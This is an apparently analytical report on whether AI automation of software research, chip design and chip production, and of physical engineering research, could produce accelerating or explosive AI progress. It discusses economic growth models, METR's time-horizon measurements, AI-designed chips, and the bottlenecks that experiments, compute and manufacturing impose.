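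Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training of models used only 10 percent. A researcher with a thousand ideas and enough compute to test ten would gain little from having a million ideas. But a good researcher chooses better experiments and learns more from small ones. The biggest open question about the software loop is how far thinking can replace experiments.

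Whitfill and Wu express it as the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the number of chips is fixed, then ask under what conditions algorithms would improve explosively. Their answer, in the notation of the idea equation, is as follows.

| Labour and compute in research | Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
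|---|---|---|
| Easy to substitute | Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Intermediate | Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight above 1 |
| Hard to substitute | Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

If labour can't easily substitute for compute, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort only up to a ceiling set by compute. Growth could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. In the intermediate case, with labour's weight at 0.55, r would have to exceed 1.8 for growth to explode, well above the estimates of around 1.

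To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in that period. If the two are easy to substitute, laboratories should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher, and they did. Compute per researcher rose by 2.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that elasticity, limited compute would not stop the software loop.

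But the largest models also grew enormously, and a test on a tiny model may not show what works on a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second economic model, which assumes that researchers need experiments at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. Under this model, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

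Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory and year. In the second model, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it constant, and the data can reveal little about its effect. The first model has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

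METR's findings are some evidence against the extreme case, in which extra labour is useless without more experiments. In that case, AI could hardly have caused most of a twofold acceleration, though it could have caused a smaller part if compute grew as Tadepalli suspects. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Laboratories could test this better by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier test, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

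Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They think software progress could plausibly keep accelerating once AI does all the research, even on a fixed stock of chips. One of their reasons is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Whether this happens depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's models is right. If researchers can keep their test models the same size, they can run more experiments as algorithms improve. But if useful experiments must be near the size of the largest models, and laboratories use every efficiency gain to train larger ones, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

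In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that, after full automation, there is about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been making about two years of progress, measured at the earlier pace, in one year, without full automation but with a growing supply of chips. The three-year threshold is therefore not very far above METR's estimate of the current pace, while the ten-year threshold would require something new.

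### How long each round takes

Even if experiments required few resources, training a new model would still take time, and the model could not help with the next one until that training was done. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle of this loop takes the "generation time" and argues that mathematical models that assume continuous growth overlook its importance.

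In the usual growth equations, capability can reach infinity at a finite date, but it cannot if it improves in separate rounds of fixed length. If every round takes six months, only 20 fit into ten years, so capability is still finite at the end even if it squares each round. But if the rounds take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5 and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and capability becomes infinite even if each round adds only a fixed amount. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, each six months divided by the round number, do not shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

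An AI system can complete some rounds of improvement in seconds by rewriting the software tools around it, but these changes alone soon stop helping. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord expects each of these times to reach a minimum. AI progress would then speed up while the rounds got shorter, settle into faster exponential growth, and level off as it neared some limit on capability.

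That faster exponential growth could still be extreme. If each round makes AI 50 percent more capable, capability grows 2.25-fold a year with six-month rounds and about 130-fold a year with one-month rounds. Ord warns that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

Ord's argument also means that the 15 percent threshold can't establish whether growth becomes infinite. That depends on how returns behave at every higher level, and the measurement covers only a few index points. The same limit applies to what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation of METR's finding, which reaches superintelligence within a year. Ord suggests that laboratories might have to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

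Another reason for caution is that AI helps with some parts of model development more than others. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even making that step free would only double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the loop passes the threshold for a while and then stalls because of the parts AI has not improved. Data may be one of those parts. Some algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so with a fixed stock of chips, further improvements of this kind would eventually stop helping.

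### Better at AI research, or better at everything

An AI system could become very good at the particular skills needed to find algorithms without improving as fast at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the software loop. If the loop's total strength is 1.2, for example, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. But if each 1 percent improvement in algorithms weakens the effect of further improvements on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, and they do not accelerate.

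This could happen because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. Developers can automatically reward a model for a faster program or a correct proof, but rewarding a good business decision is harder because its results may take years to appear. METR's latest tests show such a gap. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. The latest tests add tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the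 abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The same tests included work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Ord adds that even an infinite horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system could still be bad at learning on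 the job.

AI research needs some of the judgement that models lack. Anthropic says in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's extrapolated trend in the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 percent success. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure for real research work and 41 times Google's. Models' weaker performance on open-ended work than on checkable work may therefore slow the software loop as well as its effects on the economy.

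A narrow acceleration would add much less to economic growth than the growth models imply, because those models assume that an improvement in software raises AI's output in every task it does. Mathematics and programming could advance quickly while hospitals, sales departments and building sites changed slowly. However, narrow progress could also lead to broader capability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while optimising its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while in use. Companies could then train AI for jobs that have too little data today.

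## Automating the design and manufacture of chips

A limited supply of chips for experiments slows the software loop. AI can ease that limit by helping engineers design better chips or helping factories make more. Chip research also has the largest weight in the explosion condition, so forecasts of explosive growth depend heavily on how much of that research AI can take over. The clearest results so far come from chip design, which is only part of chip research.

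### From a plan to a working chip

A chip starts as an architecture, which is a plan of its processing units, its memory and how data moves between them. Engineers turn the plan into code that describes the circuits, written in a language such as Verilog. They test this code for errors, a step called verification, and then choose a position on the silicon for every component and wire. Sending the finished layout to a factory is called tape-out. The factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers in many layers. Packaging then adds each chip's outside connections, and often its memory, before the chip is installed in a data centre.

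Mistakes are much more expensive in chips than in software. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing an advanced chip to market at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months for a team of hundreds. A software update can't repair a faulty circuit, and another tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, so verification often takes more than half the budget.

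The time after tape-out is harder to estimate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says only that printing a stock of new chips takes "many months". Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) assumes four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use.

| Step | What AI did in 2025 and 2026 | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
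| Architecture | Proposed and compared whole designs | 18 to 36 months for all four design steps |
| Logic design | Wrote and rewrote circuit code | |
| Verification | Wrote tests and traced faults | |
| Layout | Placed blocks and operated layout tools | |
| Fabrication | Design agents stop before this step | Many months |
| Packaging | Design agents stop before this step | No separate estimate |
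| Installation | Assigned jobs to chips already in use | About 4 months from sale to use |

### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

The best-known AI system for chip layout is Google's AlphaChip, which Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues presented in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). It places a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, one at a time on an empty rectangle. At the end it receives a score that is higher when the wires are short and not too crowded, and over many attempts it learns which placements score well. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of autonomous chip design, classes this trial-and-error method as reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which the system first trains on other blocks. In the 2021 tests, AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of Google's engineers on power, speed and area.

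Google has since used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPUs, the chips that train and run its AI models. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2 percent shorter than in the engineers' layouts, and 25 blocks of a later generation, Trillium, with wires 6.2 percent shorter.

Some chip researchers doubted that the method was better than existing ones. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested an open version and found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested older types of chips.

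The objection about pre-training is serious, because a system that learns from experience loses its main advantage without pre-training. But Google keeps its TPU designs secret, so outsiders can't repeat the most relevant test. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternative.

### AlphaEvolve's small gains

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve, the system that shortened the training of language models by 1 percent, to improve chip design. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised. Google planned to include the change in an upcoming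 TPU.

AlphaEvolve's other hardware result, a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, needs no new chips. A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free, or the reverse. The new rule reduces this waste, recovering on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that AI compute doubles every seven months, which means it grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it grows by 0.7 percent about every two days. Gains like AlphaEvolve's are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they could drive a feedback loop only if AI kept finding them very quickly.

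### Agents that design whole chips

AI systems designed complete processors before the current generation of language models appeared. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes a program that worked out a processor's logic in five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The resulting chip, Enlightenment-1, was manufactured and ran the Linux operating system. It performed about as well as an Intel 80486SX, a processor from the early 1990s.

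Newer systems use language models to follow the same steps as a human team. Verkor, a chip-design company, gave its Design Conductor agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor. In 12 hours, the agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, coded and tested each module, and compared the whole processor with a trusted simulator. When their results differed, it traced the fault. In one case, the processor was still executing instructions that a jump should have made it skip. The agent then produced finished layouts for several variants and kept the fastest.

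In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 GHz, slightly short of the 1.6 GHz that Verkor had asked for, and performed about as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* points out that nobody had manufactured it and that its layout uses an academic model of a factory process. The design is also tiny, covering less than 0.003 square millimetres without its memory caches, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, covers about 800.

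Krishna and colleagues found that the agent made mistakes an experienced engineer would avoid. It sometimes reasoned about Verilog as if it ran line by line like ordinary software, when the parts of a circuit all work at once. It also once expected fewer lines of code to make a faster circuit. The agent eventually corrected such errors using measurements from the layout tools. It also needed precise goals. Without an explicit limit on clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

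A second version, using models released in April 2026, handled tasks 80 times as large. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report in *Design Conductor 2.0* that it spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that reduces a language model's memory use. The agent chose the architecture itself and fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. Verification was still incomplete. A shortage of simulation servers meant the agent could run the full model only on texts of 64 tokens (word fragments), although Krishna and colleagues would have liked to test up to 32,000. They found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

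General coding agents can now also attempt analog circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), they run the entire design process from a command line and write their own checking scripts. But *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with real design tools.

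In November 2026 the start-up Architect Labs presented Frostbite, a processor architecture designed by AI agents. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core in tests before manufacture. People chose the 25 test programs and, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. On the 15 programs the agents had not tuned for, Frostbite still did 3.83 times as much work per watt, so most of the gain carried over. But the conventional core was an in-order core, a simple type that executes instructions strictly in sequence, and faster types might narrow the gap.

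### What AI has contributed to commercial chips

OpenAI has gone beyond simulation and used its models to change the circuits of Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. It describes the changes as expert-level design improvements. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that the models redesigned a multiplier to take up 15 percent less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. It also reports that the models' changes overall reduced the circuit area of the chip's vector unit by about 13 percent and of its matrix unit by about 10 percent, and that tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

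A 13 percent reduction leaves room for 15 percent more of the same circuits. For decades, chip density doubled every two years, so a 15 percent gain took about five months. OpenAI's models therefore achieved the equivalent of several months of historical progress, but only in these two units and without improving how factories make chips.

OpenAI also worked with the chip company AMD on parts of AMD's main graphics processor, which AMD's engineers had already optimised. The models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 percent. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally take about a year. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture.

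Jalapeño reached tape-out in about nine months, compared with a usual 18 to 24, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, also reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. Both projects suggest a speed-up of two to three times. Verkor forecasts a much larger one, with teams using such agents to finish the most complex designs in three to six months. The speed-up so far may overstate the effect of AI, since OpenAI had an experienced partner in Broadcom and nobody has published a comparison with a similar project without AI.

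Chip-design software companies are now building AI agents into their tools. Synopsys, one of the largest, plans to release seven specialised agents by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). It is also developing a model with OpenAI that will operate its tools (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). Such partnerships could help with a shortage of training data. Huxiu considers data and proprietary designs the main barrier in the field, because most real designs never leave the companies that made them.

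### How much faster design shortens the cycle

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design, which is at the low end of Krishna and colleagues' range, and another 12 to manufacture, package and install. The 12 months are an assumption and include the four months between sale and use.

| Design time | Time after tape-out | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 9 months, as for Jalapeño | 12 months | 21 months |
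| 3 months, Verkor's most optimistic forecast | 12 months | 15 months |
| 1.8 months, a 90 percent cut | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| None | 12 months | 12 months |

Cutting design time by 90 percent shortens the whole cycle by only 54 percent. If design originally took 36 months, the same cut would reduce the total from 48 months to 15.6. Further improvements in design would save less than two months in the first case and less than four in the second, and any other savings would have to come from factories and data centres. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

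Companies can start designing a chip before the previous one reaches customers, so they can release new chips more often than every 30 months even if each takes that long. But this overlap does not shorten the feedback loop. An AI model released today can improve only unfinished designs, so its help reaches data centres after a year or more under these assumptions. Forethought puts the time to train a leading AI model at about three months, so software could go through at least four rounds of improvement in the same period.

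Faster design also reduces how far ahead designers have to guess what AI models will need. Verkor published its TurboQuant accelerator about six weeks after Google promoted the algorithm, so a chip based on it would suit much more recent software than one that spent two years in design.

### Better chips and more chips

Forethought separates two feedback loops in hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and produce more chips, which can run more AI.

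| | Chip technology loop | Chip production loop |
|---|---|---|
| Work for AI | Research at chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers | All work from mining raw materials to running the factories |
| Main delays | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print chips | Years to build new factories |
| Room for improvement | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

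Some improvements in chip technology reach production sooner than others. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay. Improvements from researchers at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, take longer because ASML has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them. Discoveries in basic materials science can take even longer to reach a product.

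Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and finally chip production. Chip researchers do more varied work than software researchers and pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, so AI companies have little data on what they do. Testing new chip technology also requires physical experiments. Forethought estimates about a 75 percent chance that software and chip technology together would sustain an acceleration in AI progress, and about a 90 percent chance if AI also takes over chip production. It calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

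The loops also reinforce each other, because better chips matter only once operators install them. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, at least 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is less than a year old, so a better design can spread through most of the stock within a year or two of entering production. If production only replaced old chips, and each lasted five years, a new design would reach only a fifth of the stock in its first year. A slowdown in chip production would therefore weaken the technology loop too.

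### What a return of five measures

The return of about 5 for chip research compares all the hardware industry's research with all its progress, which Forethought measures in calculations per dollar. This progress includes smaller transistors, better printing machines, purer materials, improved factory processes and better circuit design. An AI system that laid out chips perfectly would do only a small part of this work.

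Suppose that AI takes over a tenth of the tasks in hardware research, such as those in circuit design, and that the standard formula for combining tasks holds. Doubling AI labour then raises total research input by 7 percent. If r is 5, this eventually makes chips 41 percent better, whereas the same doubling would make them 32 times better if AI did all the research. The share of all hardware research that AI can do is therefore more informative about whether the explosion condition is met than an estimate of how much faster engineers finish a layout.

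The historical figure also includes companies' spending on laboratories, test wafers and machines. AI can replace the researchers but not this equipment, and Forethought agrees that counting only mental work would lower the estimate. If labour accounted for half of research input, for example, r would fall to 2.5. Forethought still thinks that doubling the mental work would probably more than double chip performance per dollar.

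Physical limits are another reason not to project the figure far ahead. Forethought estimates that today's kind of chip can improve about another hundredfold, and that chips could improve about a millionfold before reaching a basic limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. At a return of 5, a 2.5-fold increase in research would produce the hundredfold improvement, and a 16-fold increase would produce the millionfold one. Automated research could easily grow that much, so either the returns will fall well below 5 or the technology loop will reach these limits soon after it starts.

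### What limited chip output does to compute

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, shows how much chip supply matters when other resources are available. It has plenty of electricity, but US export controls restrict the technology it can use to make chips. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

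They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate the power capacity of Horinger's buildings, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones were in operation. Together these have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, an American site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated later in November 2026, lists that site at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, which would lower the figure to 5.5 percent.

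The gap comes from both the quality and the number of chips. A 910C does the work of 0.76 H100s, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do the work of about 2.5. If Colossus 2 used only these newer chips, the 14-fold gap would mean its chips were about 3.5 times as powerful and four times as numerous. Huawei would then need to improve both its technology and its production to catch up.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2 in November, so the gap between the two sites can't be explained simply by Huawei spreading its chips over more places. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output of total computing power at roughly a 25th of Nvidia's.

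Better design software would do little about the causes of this gap. Epoch AI identifies the supply of high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint at first, and expects the performance of each chip to become more important by 2028. Huawei is limited to older manufacturing processes and hopes to compensate by stacking circuits on top of each other. Stacking is partly a design solution, but Huawei's first AI chip to use it will not arrive until 2030.

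New buildings will not close the gap soon either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates that the site's buildings have taken about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation, with about three months needed to install the servers. It projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about a tenth of what Colossus 2 already has.

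## Engineering research that needs physical experiments

Engineers who work on batteries, alloys, engines or drugs more often have to make and test physical samples than chip designers, who can check most of a design on a computer before they pay a factory to make it. Research in these fields raises productivity across the economy, and the extra output helps pay for more chips and more research. But AI can directly speed up only part of this work, because the rest takes place in laboratories, workshops and test sites.

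### From an idea to an approved product

An engineering project outside computing usually passes through seven stages, and engineers often return to an earlier one when something fails.

| Stage | Work that AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading papers, proposing materials or mechanisms | Deciding which problem is worth solving |
| Design | Drawing parts, comparing options | Trading off cost, weight and safety |
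| Simulation | Writing and running models of heat, stress or chemistry | Collecting measurements to check the model |
| Prototype | Planning recipes, ordering parts | Making, curing and assembling parts |
| Test | Choosing tests, analysing results | Waiting for wear, ageing or cell growth |
| Scale-up | Tracing faults, adjusting settings | Building and running production equipment |
| Certification | Drafting documents, finding gaps in the evidence | Required tests, trials and official review |

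Some tests have a minimum length. If a new battery cell has to survive 3,000 charges, and each cycle of charging and discharging takes two hours, the test lasts 250 days. An AI system could propose the cell's recipe in an afternoon and analyse the measurements as they arrive, but the test would take just as long. Testing a hundred cells at once shows more reliably how many fail early, but it doesn't shorten the test. Engineers can shorten it by heating the cells so that they age faster, but they first need to learn from slower tests how heat changes the ageing.

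Scale-up is difficult because large equipment behaves differently from small equipment. A tank with the same shape as a laboratory flask and ten times the width holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times the surface through which heat can escape, so a reaction that stays cool in the flask may overheat in the tank. After scale-up, certification depends on how much evidence officials want, and in medicine much of that evidence comes from trials on people.

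Most projects repeat the prototype and test stages, so development time depends on both the number of rounds and the length of each. Five rounds of three months take 15 months. If better predictions cut the number to two, the same work takes six months. AI can therefore save a lot of time in physical research by making some experiments unnecessary, even if it doesn't speed up the rest.

### Benjamin Jones's model

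The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how far the remaining tasks limit the gain. His model describes a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among many tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. Machines, which include AI but also microscopes and centrifuges, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. If machines become λ times as productive, the rate of progress initially rises by a factor of

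(1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) × s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Here s is the share of the research budget spent on machines. The parameter θ is negative and measures the strength of bottlenecks. The further it is below zero, the more the weakest tasks limit the total.

In Jones's main example, θ is −1 and s is one third, so the formula describes a laboratory that works on one project at a time and pays for its staff and machines all year. Staff take eight months to do their tasks and machines take four, so a project lasts 12 months. If the machines' tasks became instant and free, those four months would disappear, and the laboratory could spend the money saved on 50% more staff. A project would then take 5.3 months, making progress 2.25 times as fast.

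That is the limit for infinitely productive machines. A tenfold improvement gives a factor of 1.7, and a hundredfold improvement gives 2.0, so most of the possible gain comes early. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators does the other half as before, even infinitely productive AI speeds up progress by only 44 percent.

The gains are much larger if AI also takes over people's tasks. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of those tasks makes progress four times as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it 225 times as fast. But the 225 figure applies only if all the equipment has become infinitely productive too. If half of the machine budget still goes to ordinary equipment, progress is about 18 times as fast.

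Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. With θ at −1, AI can do this only if the tasks it doesn't improve account for less than 32 percent of the original budget, however good it is at everything else. Pure mathematics and software design could meet this condition. Jones expects only modest acceleration in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

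The model also assumes that spending more money can speed up the remaining work, which is often wrong for physical tests. If the staff's eight months were a fixed waiting time, the project would finish only 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could start other projects with the spare money, so its total output might still rise 2.25-fold. But the wait would still slow a feedback loop, because nobody can build on a result before it arrives.

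### How much research spending goes to equipment

Jones sets the machine share at one third because people account for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics. Much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials, so the share that better AI could improve is smaller.

Research may rely more on capital as scientists use more AI. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2023) estimated how labour and capital contribute to new ideas in two areas of computer vision. They found that deep-learning research, which trains large neural networks on data, relies more on capital than traditional research does. They conclude that if other sciences adopt deep learning, investment could make scientists more productive and speed up economic growth.

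Giving capital more weight in research would strengthen the loop in which higher output pays for better-equipped research. In Davidson and colleagues' model without AI, capital has a weight of 0.1 in research, and each round of the loop adds about a twentieth of the previous improvement. With a weight of one third and their other values unchanged, each round would add about a sixth, which is more than three times as much but still far too little for an explosion.

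Computer vision is a favourable case, however, because its main equipment is computers, which have been getting cheaper for decades and which AI can use directly. A chemistry laboratory also needs ovens, reagents and people to handle them, and a larger equipment budget there would not necessarily give AI more to do.

### Scientists save time but have more ideas to test

Scientists already report that AI saves them time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey with about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. The survey covered 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). They reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, saving seven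 hours would allow about 21 percent more of the same work.

According to Gamble, nearly half of the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation. The growing backlog fits that conclusion, but it could also mean that AI suggests many ideas not worth testing. Scientists also spend time checking AI output. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests.

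Usage records show the same gap between digital and physical work. Gathering data takes 28.6 percent of scientists' research time but accounts for only 11.5 percent of their research sessions with Anthropic's Claude. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) adds that scientists hardly use Claude for tasks such as purifying mixtures in a laboratory.

Evidence from inside laboratories would be more useful than surveys or chat records. A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers seemed to provide such evidence on AI in a materials laboratory, but MIT disowned the paper in May 2025. An editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) quotes the university as having "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The study therefore can't count as evidence either way.

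### From doubled output to a sixteenfold gain

In Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and their colleagues estimate how much more research each field could produce on the same budget in three scenarios. To do this, they matched 207,049 Claude sessions from August and September 2026 to a list of 7,262 research tasks, rated how well AI could do each task, and surveyed 528 researchers.

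| Field | Today's AI, used everywhere | AI does 75 percent of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | About 8 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | About 7 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 times | 3 to 4 times |

The first scenario assumes that AI takes over between 27 and 52 percent of researchers' hours, depending on the field. The ceiling of about 16 comes from assuming that an AI agent costs $30 an hour and needs 0.2 hours to save a researcher one hour, so that $6 of AI use replaces $95 of labour. As 新智元 points out, halving the cost of AI would double the ceiling.

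AI speeds up laboratory fields much less than most others because physical work takes up about 40 percent of researchers' time there, compared with about 4 percent in most other fields. In Benjamin Jones's model with θ at −1, a field that spends 40 percent of its budget on physical work and hands the rest to AI at a sixteenth of the cost makes 3.3 times as much progress. Even if the AI were free, it would make only 6.25 times as much.

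The figures for laboratory sciences are probably too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the scenarios do not fully account for spending on equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. If equipment takes a third of the budget and AI does not improve it, the 3.3-fold gain in the same model falls to about twofold.

The ratings of what AI can do are also uncertain. A language model sorted the sessions and produced most of the study's main measures. 박정환's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that the model chose the correct task for 69 percent of 5,000 artificial transcripts, though it did better on broader categories. Such errors affect the current scenario more than the last one, which assumes that AI can do everything except physical work.

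These limits make the explosion condition harder to meet. In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating all general research contributes 0.53 to the sum. If AI could do only 60 percent of that research, as in a typical laboratory field, the contribution would fall to 0.32. Even the lower figure depends on more AI labour compensating for the shortage of physical work, which is not possible in Jones's model.

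### Whether better reasoning can replace experiments

Hermle and colleagues assume that the amount of physical work per discovery stays fixed. People who expect faster progress think better AI would reduce it by simulating more accurately, choosing tests better, and using robots to run many tests at once.

Simulation works best when engineers know the relevant equations. They can calculate the airflow around a wing or the stress in a bridge, then build only the most promising designs. How a new molecule behaves in the body is much harder to calculate, so researchers train models on past measurements instead. Those models are less reliable for unfamiliar cases. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists filling gaps in well-studied areas among AI's strengths, but thinks moving into areas with little data still requires human judgement.

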